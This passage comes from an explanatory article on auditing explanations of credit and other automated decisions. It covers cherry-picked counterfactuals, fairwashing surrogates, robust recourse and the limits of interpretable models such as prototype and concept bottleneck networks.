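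The new sample has to come from the same population. If the auditor uses a national survey instead of the lender's own applicants, the scores may change because they are now measured against a different population. The method used by Laberge and colleagues hides only one sensitive feature at a time. They developed it only for versions of SHAP that use independent replacement, though most of the standard software uses those versions.

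### Manipulation or ordinary instability

Ruling out chance does not prove intent. A lender may have taken its baseline from last month's applications because they were the easiest to find, and last month may have been unusual.

The same uncertainty affects altered models. Anders and colleagues note that training leaves a model's behaviour on inputs unlike real data essentially to chance, so two honest training runs can produce models with similar decisions but different explanations. Heo and colleagues say that a regulator could detect their kind of manipulation only with the original model or the training data, which companies usually keep private. An auditor who has the data can train the model several times and see how much the explanations vary. If the lender's explanation falls well outside that range, chance variation in training does not explain the difference.

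Without that access, the auditor can often establish only that the explanation is unreliable. That is enough to reject it and ask for another, because a wrong explanation is no more useful to a refused applicant if the error was accidental. To accuse the lender of fairwashing, the auditor needs evidence of what the lender did, such as records showing that it computed an unfavourable explanation first and then changed the sample or the model.

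## Checking how a counterfactual was chosen

A counterfactual is easy to verify, but the lender usually sends a refused applicant only one of many valid ones. For example, an income of 62 would have secured the loan, and so would 7.5 years of employment. An applicant who receives one of these can't tell why the lender chose it or what else the lender could have sent.

### How the scale decides the answer

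Lenders that want a neutral rule can report the smallest change. Income and employment have different units, however, so the lender first has to put them on a common scale. It could divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants differ. If the standard deviations are 15 for income and 4 for years employed, the two changes are

- income: 22 / 15 = 1.47
- years employed: 5.5 / 4 = 1.38

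The extra years are the smaller change, so the lender tells the applicant to keep working. Suppose the lender calculates the standard deviation of income from five years of applications instead of one, and gets 20. The income change shrinks to 22 / 20 = 1.10, which makes it the smaller change, so the lender tells the same applicant to earn more even though the model that refused them is the same.

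Other common ways to measure a change give yet more answers:

| How the lender measures a change | Smallest sufficient change, with debt fixed |
|---|---|
| Total standard deviations, with 15 for income | 5.5 more years |
| Total standard deviations, with 20 for income | 22 more income |
| Straight-line distance, with 15 for income | 10.3 more income and 2.93 more years |
| Number of features changed | a tie between 22 more income and 5.5 more years |

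Wachter and colleagues used another valid scale, the median absolute deviation, which a few very high earners hardly affect.

Real models have more features and therefore more counterfactuals. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, had a language model propose changes to cases from four datasets about loans, credit and income, and ran each proposal through the decision model. With 30 calls to the language model per case, the search found an average of 75 distinct counterfactuals. It could change at most five features, and only features that a person can alter, and the count treated similar numbers as the same. DiCE, a widely used program that searches for varied counterfactuals, found 21. The language-model search took nearly four minutes per case, against about a second for DiCE, but a lender looking for a convenient explanation could easily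 wait that long.

### How much room a provider has

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists three ways a provider can get a more convenient explanation without changing the model or its data. The provider can switch to another method, change the settings of the current one, or rerun a program that makes random choices until the result suits them. The paper illustrates the first by running ten counterfactual programs on a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program found no counterfactual. Another changed only the applicant's bank account status, a third changed only their other investments, and a fourth changed all 14 features, including sex.

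Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, tested ten programs on 40 datasets, with two types of model and 200 cases per dataset. By choosing among the programs, a provider could, on average, keep 99.6% of a case's features out of its explanation, and could put about 62% of them in. These results depended heavily on the dataset and the choice of programs, but hardly at all on the type of model.

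The 99.6% is less worrying than it sounds, because most counterfactuals change only some of the features, and a feature that the model ignores ought to be left out. Brughmans and colleagues also counted features one at a time, whereas a provider that wants to hide both sex and marital status needs a single counterfactual that avoids both. The two percentages are more informative together. If a provider can leave out 99.6% of features and include 62%, there must be at least 61% that it can either include or leave out as it chooses. If it uses only the four programs that look purely for small changes, it still has that choice for about a third of features.

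Some of these counterfactuals are absurd. One of the datasets, Adult, contains census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted that one widowed woman did not. One program reversed the prediction by changing her to a never-married man whose relationship status was "wife". Two other programs reversed it by increasing only her capital gain. All of these counterfactuals were valid.

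A provider may want to hide discrimination, avoid blame for an error or steer people towards a product it sells. Goethals and colleagues also describe a lender that gives easy advice to the applicants it likes and discouraging advice to the rest. It could tell one refused applicant to earn 22 more and tell another, with identical figures, to wait five and a half years. The model refuses both applicants, so an auditor who compared only its decisions would miss the difference in treatment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, had already warned that explanations of this kind give decision makers unchecked power. Providers have the same power over counterfactual SHAP, because its scores depend on which counterfactuals they use as the baseline.

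### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, turned the complaint into something an auditor can try to test. They start with every counterfactual that the provider's procedure could produce for an applicant x:

candidates(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in 𝒜 }

F is the set of models that the provider considers, 𝒜 is the set of explanation methods, and A_f(x) is the counterfactual that method A returns for model f. If a method makes random choices, each random seed (the number that fixes those choices) counts as a separate method. A utility function then scores the candidates, for example by how small the change is, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

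rank(e) > 1

so anything except the top candidate counts. If the lender says that it reports the smallest change, using standard deviations of 15 and 4, then the extra years rank first and the extra income ranks second. Sending the extra income would be cherry-picking.

Cherry-picking, under this definition, does not depend on intent. A clerk who sends the second candidate by mistake has still cherry-picked. A lender does not cherry-pick if it adopts an unhelpful rule in advance and follows it. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and that the provider set it before seeing any explanations.

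A dishonest provider can break that assumption by choosing the rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider omits part of what it did. In their example, a refused loan applicant has five candidate counterfactuals. Under a rule that prefers the fewest changed features, the top candidate changes income and gender. The provider doesn't want to mention gender, so it claims to have used straight-line distance on rescaled features. A candidate that changes income, job type and age now ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard, and an auditor told only about the second has no obvious reason to object. The lender in the earlier loan example could do the same by choosing a standard deviation of 20 after deciding to send the counterfactual that asks for extra income.

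### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated models, methods and ranking rule, with code and seeds | Whether each explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial procedural access | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the procedure could plausibly have produced the explanations |
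| Explanation-only access | The explanations, perhaps pooled by several applicants | Very little, unless they contradict something the provider has claimed |

Even with full access, an auditor can check only what the provider states. The auditor can rerun the stated procedure and get exactly the same explanations without learning what else the provider tried.

#### Full access

Hinns and colleagues simulated an audit on the Adult data. The provider used a random forest and ran DiCE with ten seeds to generate ten candidates for each case. It secretly avoided reporting candidates that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to report the nearest candidate, the auditor could catch it because some of the reported explanations were further away than others on the list. When it claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changed features, the auditor found nothing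 wrong in the first 10 cases, but found evidence of the manipulation in 8 of the first 100.

The provider went undetected in the other 92 because of ties. The number of changed features is a small whole number, so several candidates often share the best score, and the provider can pick one that leaves sex unchanged. A lender that promises the fewest changes can likewise choose which explanation to give the refused applicant, since the extra income and the extra years each change one feature. A rule with many ties therefore barely constrains the provider unless the provider also states in advance how it will break them.

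Auditors can make selection much harder to miss by checking more cases. If selection shows in 8% of cases, a random sample of 10 will miss it about 43% of the time, but a sample of 36 will miss it less than 5% of the time. Checking a few dozen more cases takes little extra work once the auditor has the code. A provider that tried 50 seeds and disclosed only the ten it liked is a harder problem.

#### Partial access

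If cherry-picked explanations look worse than honest ones, for example by changing more features than necessary, an auditor might be able to spot them without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the seed of the model in some runs and the seed of DiCE in others. They ran each of 100 seed choices twice, once allowing changes to every feature and once only to the non-sensitive ones, and averaged the results over the same 500 cases.

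In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so excluding some features can lead it to a counterfactual with few changes sooner. In the other 75 pairs the restricted search did no better, which suggests that hiding the sensitive features usually meant changing more of the others. But an auditor normally sees one run, and that run could easily have come from an honest provider with a different seed. Changing the DiCE version affected the results even more than changing the seed.

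These experiments used one dataset, one type of model and mainly one program, which doesn't search thoroughly for the best counterfactual. A program that always found the smallest change would produce less random variation that could conceal a provider's manipulation. Auditors who can query the model also don't have to rely on the provider's counterfactuals. If they suspect that the model uses applicants' sex, they can change it on a sample of applications and compare the decisions.

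#### Explanations only

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if there are no restrictions on the models, methods or ranking rules. Every possible counterfactual is then a candidate, because some model and method would produce it. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no candidate ranks higher than the reported one, and no general procedure can do that in a finite number of steps.

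The proof applies only when there are no restrictions at all, which is true of few audits. An auditor who knows the loan formula and the lender's scale can find the smallest change with two divisions. The proof also concerns showing that a provider followed the rule it was supposed to follow. An auditor who knows that rule can show that the provider broke it by finding a single better candidate.

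A claim about the type of model can also help. Suppose the lender says it uses a linear formula, but tells one applicant to earn more and another to earn less. A linear formula gives income the same weight for everyone, so the lender's account must be false. Hinns and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model gives a positive decision when a person either is of a particular gender or has an income above 50,000, but not both. Applicants who pooled their letters could expose such a contradiction without access to the model, although they still wouldn't know which explanations the lender had held back.

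### Counterfactuals that only look fair

Auditors also use counterfactuals to compare groups. If refused women need much larger changes than refused men to get a loan, the model may be unfair even when it refuses both at the same rate. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can train it to pass this test.

Many counterfactual programs start from the applicant's own values and move in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the result. They stop when no small step helps, which may be far from the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks for which the search ended equally far from the applicant's values in both groups. But after one small, fixed change to the input, the search found a much nearer counterfactual for the favoured group. In their illustration, the change added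 half a year to a man's age. An owner who knew about the change could offer that group easier terms, while an auditor who ran the ordinary search would see equal treatment.

On Communities and Crime, a dataset with 99 numerical features, the hidden change cut the average size of the favoured group's counterfactuals by a factor of 2.3 to 20.1, depending on the program. In the most extreme case, the favoured group's average fell from 35.3, close to the protected group's 35.7, to 1.8. On German credit data, with 7 numerical features, the change roughly halved the average size. The manipulated networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

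This differs from cherry-picking because auditors can run the search themselves and still get a misleading comparison. The most effective defence was to start the search from a randomly shifted copy of the input, which reduced the factor of 20.1 to 1.2. Slack and colleagues say this defence reduces accuracy, since the network they trained against it was only about 75% accurate, compared with 81% before. But the noise changes only the search, so an honest owner's model would stay as accurate as before. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also helped, although a network with a quarter of the parameters was 72% accurate instead of 80%.

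An auditor can go a little further by starting the search from many points and keeping the nearest counterfactual found. The experiments assumed that the owner knew which program the auditor would use, so an auditor has some reason to keep that private. These concerns don't apply to the original loan formula, because its score is linear and the search can't get stuck at a point that only appears to be the nearest counterfactual.

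### Counterfactuals that stop being true

Suppose the lender honestly tells the applicant that an income of 62 would be enough, and the applicant finds a new job that pays 62. If the lender counts only years in the current job, employment drops from 2 years to 0. The new score is 62 + 0 − 20 = 42, and the lender refuses the application again. The original counterfactual was correct, but only for a change in income alone.

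Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, find that nearly all existing programs produce counterfactuals of this kind. A stronger kind would guarantee the new decision whatever happened to the other features. In the loan example, having an income of 50 and no debt guarantees approval for any length of employment. But Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide such a guarantee using only values that differ from the applicant's own. For instance, if a model approves people who meet exactly one of two conditions, an applicant who meets neither can be approved by meeting one, but only if the other stays unmet. A lender that sends an ordinary counterfactual should therefore also state what has to stay the same.

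The model can change as well. Lenders retrain their models as new data comes in, and an applicant may need a year or more to act on the advice. If the weight on debt went from −2 to −2.5, an applicant with an income of 62, 2 years of employment and a debt of 10 would score 45.

Researchers have responded with robust recourse. Recourse is a change that would secure a better decision, and it is robust if it still works after the model changes within some limit. Suppose the lender might later move any one weight by a tenth. For an applicant relying on a higher income, the worst case is that the weight on income falls to 0.9, which raises the income needed from 62 to 68.9. If all three weights could move by a tenth at once, the applicant would need 72. The required raise grows from 22 to 28.9 in the first case (31% more) and to 32 in the second (45% more).

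Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, write the general problem as

minimise over x the largest value, over all allowed models θ, of ℓ(f_θ(x), 1) + λ c(x, x₀)

Here x₀ is the original application, x is the changed one, and c is the size of the change. The loss ℓ is high when model θ is unlikely to approve x, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. Kyaw and colleagues call the whole sum the "price", so the price can double without the applicant having to change twice as much.

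A newer method provably finds the lowest price for linear models and related models such as logistic regression when the total change in the weights is limited. On two loan datasets, an older method called ROAR gave prices at least 21% higher under the same limit, and in one setting 26 times as high. Some of the apparent increase from requiring robustness therefore came from poor searching. The price also depends on the kind of model change the applicant has to guard against. For logistic regression, letting every weight move by the full amount at once raised the price by 14% to 210%. For neural networks, no method could guarantee approval under the strictest tests.

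Robust recourse asks more of the applicant so that the lender can remain free to change its model. The lender could instead promise to honour its counterfactual for a year, which would require nothing extra from the applicant. Robustness also gives a lender a respectable reason to ask for more than it needs to, since one robust rule ranks an income of 72 first, while the ordinary rule ranks 62 first.

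### Safeguards

Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues want to reduce the provider's choices beforehand. They have advice for each party:

- Developers of explanation software should let users set every random seed, and should remove other hidden sources of randomness.
- Providers should disclose the complete procedure, including all settings and the computing budget. They should state the budget as a number of model runs or search steps, because a time limit gives different results on different computers.
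- Auditors should rerun the procedure, and then vary the seeds and settings to see how much the explanations change.
- Regulators should agree on standard procedures for each industry, including how to measure the size of a change.

If a method must use randomness, they suggest that a policy should fix the seeds in advance. Goethals and colleagues likewise call for agreed standards and independent audits. Until those exist, they recommend disclosing methods and settings. They also call for more use of readable models when the stakes are high.

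Brughmans and colleagues considered giving applicants every counterfactual, but thought this could overwhelm applicants and reveal the model to competitors. Merging the counterfactuals into one summary may only replace the provider's choice of counterfactual with a choice of how to merge them. The researchers settled on requiring providers to document their choices for review by a third party.

Before seeing the loan application, the lender would have to record its standard deviations, the applicants it used to calculate them and its rule for ties. With deviations of 15 and 4, it would have to tell this applicant to work for another 5.5 years, which is honest but doesn't help someone who needs the money soon. A better rule would be to report the smallest sufficient change for each feature separately. With only three features, these changes fit in a short letter, and the lender can't choose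 which one to report.

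## Checking whether an interpretable model can be taken at its word

An applicant who has the lender's formula can work out every counterfactual without relying on the lender to choose one. This is a large part of the case for interpretable models. Rudin argues that companies should use them for all high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex models afterwards. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

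1. An explanation, in her sense, is a second and simpler model that imitates the first.
2. If the imitation were perfect, the company could discard the original and use the imitation. Any explanation of a model that the company still needs must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. People who can't tell where the explanation is wrong can't trust it, or the model behind it.
4. Interpretable models are often just as accurate, so the company gains little by using anything else.

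Rudin has some evidence from lending that interpretable models can be as accurate as complex ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a complex model of credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed equally well on the data, and one of them won a prize. Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid complex models wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or at least make companies report how accurate the interpretable ones are.

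The second step doesn't cover counterfactuals such as "An income of 62 would have secured this loan", which is exactly true although nobody could use it to replace the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a separate reason, which is that decision makers often know things that aren't in the database. A loan officer who hears that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month can add the extra points to a formula, but a counterfactual about years of employment gives no way to account for the new job.

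How much of the argument holds also depends on whether a company uses "interpretable" to describe the formula that makes the decision, a simple model that imitates the real one, or a neural network with a few readable parts.

### Models that people can read directly

Points tables, rule lists and additive models are like the loan formula, in that the explanation is the computation itself. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

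score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(years employed) + f₃(debt)

Each curve depends on one feature, so a person can look up how many points an income of 40 is worth.

Some faults in an interpretable model are hard to hide because readers can find them without special software. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a points table that predicts which credit-card customers will default. Two of its entries for late payment add 5 points each, being female adds 2, and the table predicts default above 10 points. A man with both late payments and nothing else scores exactly 10, so the table predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 12, so it predicts that she will default.

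An interpretable model also makes mistakes in the data easier to find. Rudin points out that long forms like the one for COMPAS are prone to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. An applicant who can see the loan formula can immediately notice that the lender entered 2 years of employment instead of 12.

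Reading a model correctly still takes some care. This is the rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin's summary mentions only age and past crimes, but the printed list also uses sex. Take a 19-year-old man with five past offences. The first rule applies to him, so his age and sex appear to be the reasons for the prediction. But the third rule would have given the same prediction for a woman or a 50-year-old man with the same record. Being a 19-year-old man and having more than three past offences are each sufficient reasons for the prediction, so whoever writes to him can pick the one that sounds better. *No silver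 bullet* (2023) argues that interpretable models must themselves be explained, and adds that the term has no rigorous definition and probably won't get one that everybody accepts.

### Features that can stand in for each other

A readable formula is also easy to overinterpret when its features are correlated. Suppose again that the lender records each applicant's tax, which is always 40% of income. The refused applicant pays 16, and all three of these formulas give the familiar score of 28:

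| Formula (plus 4 × years − 2 × debt) | Points from income | Points from tax | Points from years and debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × income | 40 | 0 | −12 | 28 |
| 2.5 × tax | 0 | 40 | −12 | 28 |
| 2 × income − 2.5 × tax | 80 | −40 | −12 | 28 |

Each formula is a faithful explanation if the lender really uses it. But tax is irrelevant in the top row, the applicant's main strength in the middle row and a serious weakness in the bottom row. If the tax rate rose to 50%, the refused applicant would still score 28 with the top formula, but 38 with the middle one and 18 with the bottom one.

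Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of a constant and curves, not all zero, for which

constant + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

in every case in the data. In the loan example, income − 2.5 × tax is always zero. Anyone can add such a combination to an additive model without changing a single prediction on that data, but the curves change, and so does the explanation.

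Two interpretable models can be about equally accurate but disagree about which features matter, even when no two features match exactly. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) used artificial data with seven features, of which only X₁, X₅ and X₆ directly affect the outcome. X₅ is the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. Additive models made of small neural networks had an average error of 0.528 when trained on X₁, X₅ and X₆, and 0.539 when X₃ replaced X₅. Noise in the outcome alone produces an error of 0.5, and results varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy gives hardly any reason to prefer one model to the other. Yet the first model makes X₅ look important and leaves out X₃, while the second does the reverse.

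As a remedy, Siems and colleagues proposed penalising a model during training when the effects of two features rise and fall together. In one test, the penalty reduced the correlation between two effects from 0.92 to −0.03 and hardly affected accuracy. Models trained this way should be easier to read, because they are less likely to contain large effects that cancel out, like the 80 and −40 in the table.

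However, the penalty doesn't determine which features belong in the model. When two features were identical, it made the model rely on one of them at random. When their correlation was 0.9, the model more often relied on the feature that determined the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated effects can still depend on each other. This seems to have happened in the test just mentioned, where one effect ended up roughly equal to the absolute value of the other. They would rather give experts several good models than a single one.

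### Choosing among equally accurate models

Several good models usually exist. The Rashomon set contains every model h of a given type for which

error(h) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to accept. Rudin bases her optimism on this set. Limited data often can't distinguish between many quite different models, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory about why interpretable models so often do well, and doesn't claim that a simple model always exists.

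The models in the set can disagree about individual people. Two yes-or-no models disagree on a case only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong for 25% of applicants, their decisions could differ for as many as half.

Suppose the formula 1.5 × income + 2 × years employed − debt, with the same threshold of 50, predicts repayment exactly as well as the lender's formula. Under this alternative, the refused applicant scores 60 + 4 − 10 = 54 and would get the loan. The lender's formula would still explain the refusal truthfully, but the lender could no longer claim that its data required the refusal.

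Langlade and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for fairness. They searched two types of readable model, points tables and decision diagrams, for the members of the Rashomon set that most favoured and most disfavoured a protected group. Models within 1% of the best possible accuracy ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable for the group, though the range was narrower for very small models. These accuracies were measured on the training data. The points table that penalises women was 84% accurate on its training data but only 80% on new cases, so models that appear equally accurate in training may differ more in use.

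A lender that wanted to hide sex discrimination could replace sex in its formula with a job title that almost always goes with it. The formula would refuse nearly the same people, but nothing in it would look objectionable, so an auditor would have to compare approval rates for men and women to notice. Auditors can also use Langlade and colleagues' method to prove that a fairer model of the same size and nearly the same accuracy exists, at least on the training data. Such a proof would weaken a company's claim that it had no alternative.

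Rudin regards the variety of good models as an advantage because experts can choose one they understand. That is reasonable when the person choosing doesn't care which explanation results. She is also right that when people read a model directly, the explanation can't misdescribe the computation. But the explanation isn't evidence that the lender had good reasons for choosing that model.

### Surrogates

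A lender may also make decisions with a neural network and publish a simple formula that imitates it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how easily such a surrogate can mislead. They coined the term "fairwashing" and defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". Their program searches for short rule lists that agree with a model as often as possible but have a smaller gap between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. A dishonest company can then publish whichever list suits it.

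They tested the program on two random forests, one predicting income and the other predicting rearrest. On the income data, the original model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best surrogate reduced it to 5.8 points and agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the original model and the least important in the surrogate. For rearrest, a surrogate reduced the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases, and such low agreement ought to make an auditor suspicious.

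This agreement, or fidelity, can be much higher. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* repeated the experiment on four datasets with several types of model and four definitions of fairness. Surrogates with less than half the original model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit-card default. Surrogates trained without regard to fairness had only slightly higher fidelity, so the company's deception would not show up as unusually low fidelity.

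High fidelity gives little protection against a misleading surrogate. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the lender's network approves 300 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that copies every decision, except that it approves 25 of the women the network refused, has a gap of 5 points. It agrees with the network in 975 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 97.5%. If it approved 50 of the refused women, there would be no gap, and fidelity would still be 95%.

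Aïvodji and colleagues had noticed that their surrogates matched the model slightly less well on new people, which might have helped auditors detect the surrogates. The later work found that this difference doesn't help much. Surrogates built for one group of complainants matched the model about as well for people outside the group, and they also matched other models trained on the same task.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* suggests looking instead at the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. In the example with 1,000 applicants, surrogates with 95% fidelity could have any gap from 0 to 20 points, depending on whether they approve 50 more women or 50 fewer. A small gap in the one that the lender publishes is therefore almost no evidence about the network. It would be more useful to know who the 5% are. If nearly all the disagreements are women whom only the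 surrogate approves, the surrogate's errors all flatter the lender. (An auditor who can see the network's decisions can measure its gap directly and doesn't need a surrogate for this.)

A surrogate that has to explain only one decision is even less constrained. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for a rule list that reached the same decision and had a small gap among the tenth of people most similar to her. When they weighted fairness heavily enough, they found a list with no gap for every one of these women. This test is easy to pass, because a rule that rejects everybody agrees with every rejection and treats both groups identically.

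Rudin's argument therefore applies fully to surrogates, and according to the work on fairwashing, a company can also choose which decisions its surrogate gets wrong.

### Neural networks with readable parts

Unlike points tables, neural networks can handle photographs and free text, and some researchers have tried to make them interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that somebody has to verify claims that a model is interpretable by design. Their warning applies especially to these networks, because most of each one is no easier to read than any other neural network.

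#### Prototype networks

Rudin recommends prototype networks, which classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of the training photographs. Given a photograph of a bird, the network might find that the bird's head resembles the head of one clay-colored sparrow and its throat resembles the throat of another. The network multiplies each similarity score by a weight, adds up the results for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. Rudin describes these similarities and weights as the model's actual computations.

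The network converts each part of a photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists, not the pictures themselves. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a small distance between two lists means that the pictures look alike to a person. They took networks that recognised bird species, replaced the bird prototypes with parts of cars, and trained the networks a little further.

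The networks still recognised birds, with accuracy falling from 87.2% to 85.7% for one network and from 86.1% to 83.6% for another, although the smallest network dropped from 84.5% to 77.8%. One network correctly identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye was similar to a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Some of the network's other predictions seemed to depend on colour, as when it matched blue birds to blue cars.

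The headlight explanation is faithful in Rudin's sense, since the network calculated that similarity and used it, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the network recognises an auklet. The experiment should make people more cautious about ordinary prototype networks too. If a headlight can work nearly as well as a bird's eye, a picture of a matching eye is weak evidence that the network recognises eyes. People who see two similar pictures side by side will probably assume they know why the network matched them.

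Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are uninterpretable and at most explainable. That is slightly too strong, because anyone can check the final step, in which the network weights the similarities and adds them up. Every network was also somewhat less accurate with the cars, so the choice of prototypes makes some difference. But the final step is not what makes the explanation convincing.

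Another kind of prototype network doesn't store prototypes in a way that allows this replacement, but Baniecki and Biecek found a different weakness in it. They trained medical image classifiers to change their predictions whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while the explanations usually highlighted something else. In one classifier of skin lesions, the mark changed 91% of predictions, and overall accuracy went from 87.6% before the manipulation to 87.5% after it. An auditor who checked all the prototypes would not find the problem, because the images that illustrate them don't contain the mark.

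#### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. A model that identifies birds might score concepts such as a curved beak and a striped wing. A lender's model could use an applicant's bank statements to score "stable income" at 0.3 and "manageable debt" at 0.6, then calculate its prediction from the two scores with a short formula.

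Baniecki and Biecek think concept models are safer than prototype networks. People label the concepts in the training data, so nobody can replace them with parts of cars afterwards. A hidden mark might also be easier to notice, because an auditor could check whether a concept such as "curved beak" matches the bird in the photograph. However, they didn't test this, and they knew of no earlier work on hidden marks in concept models.

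Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a related weakness by measuring how far the concept scores have to move before the prediction changes. The model used 312 concepts, each scored between 0 and 1, to distinguish 15 of the dataset's 200 bird species. The reported distance for the ordinary model was 0.46, which is equivalent to one score moving by 0.46 or five scores moving by about 0.2 each. A small error in the scores could therefore change the predicted species.

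Sridhar also proposed a way of training the model to resist such changes, and reported that it increased the distance to more than 4,200. That can't be a distance between concept scores, because even changing all 312 scores from 0 to 1 would give a distance of only √312, or about 17.7. The trained model still predicts different species for different photographs, so giving one photograph the scores of another with a different prediction always changes the result, and never requires more than that distance. The reported figure must therefore measure something else, and it doesn't show that changing the concepts has become practically impossible.

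The defence also reduces accuracy more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives the figure of 4,200 alongside an accuracy loss of no more than 2.2%, but the two come from different settings. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6% in the setting that produced 4,249, while the reported distance was 14.3 in the setting that kept accuracy at 70.2%. That distance is at least possible, but Sridhar tested only one small set of birds, so it is too early to rely on the defence for anything else.

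Concept models keep more of what Rudin wants than prototype networks do. An applicant can see that "stable income" scored 0.3, dispute that score, and have someone recalculate the result with a corrected one. But nobody can see how the network got 0.3 from the bank statements, or be sure that it measured income stability and not, say, the applicant's neighbourhood. For both types of network, Rudin's argument holds for the final step, but everything before it needs the same checks as any other neural network.

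### Models that are readable for some people only

A hybrid model uses readable rules for some cases and sends the rest to a complex model. One hybrid trained on the COMPAS data has three rules, one of which predicts no rearrest for anyone aged 30 or over with no past crimes. A random forest handles everyone the rules don't cover. A company may find this a sensible compromise when rules alone aren't accurate enough, but only the people covered by the rules get a readable decision.

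Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how much the share of cases that a hybrid model decides by readable rules differs between groups. If a lender's rules decide 80% of applications from men and 30% from women, the gap is 0.5. They trained hybrids in four ways on data about rearrest, income and employment, retrained each version on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and compared the models that were about equally accurate. Gaps by age, sex or race appeared in nearly every setting and sometimes came close to 1, meaning rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. In the COMPAS data, models trained with one of the methods generally used rules less often for Black defendants than for other defendants. Gaps were usually widest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases.

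Chance also affects who gets a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this for each person as

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |share − ½|

where the share is the proportion of equally accurate hybrids that would decide the person's case by a rule. Someone whom every hybrid treats the same way scores 0. Someone who would get a rule from half of the hybrids scores 1, so whether that person can read their own decision depends on which model the company happened to train. Such cases were most common when rules and complex model shared the work fairly evenly.

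The group gaps were fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the training methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 0.05. This made the gaps much smaller on new data as well, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. The arbitrariness stayed about the same, because equal coverage for men and women doesn't determine which men and which women the rules cover.

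A hybrid offers everything that Rudin asks for only to people whose cases a rule decides. The overall share of readable decisions can hide this. A lender could write rules only for its easiest approvals, such as high earners with no debt, and truthfully report that most of its decisions are readable. Nearly every refusal would then come from the complex model, and refused applicants are the people most likely to want an explanation. An applicant who hears that the lender uses an interpretable model should therefore ask which part of it handled their application.

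## What agreement between methods shows

If the lender used a complex model to assess the application, it may instead offer the reassurance that several explanation methods all point to the same feature. This agreement is good evidence only if the methods could not easily have all made the same mistake.

### The argument from independent methods

The argument for trusting agreement has a well-known source in biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, noted that every mathematical model of a population simplifies, so a result may come from the simplifications and not from the biology. He therefore studied one problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified in different ways, and summarized the approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." A result that all the models produced probably didn't depend on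 any one simplification.

Levins concluded from three different models that species evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He was less confident that populations able to grow faster are smaller on average. That claim followed from a standard growth equation, but adding predators to the equation could reverse it.

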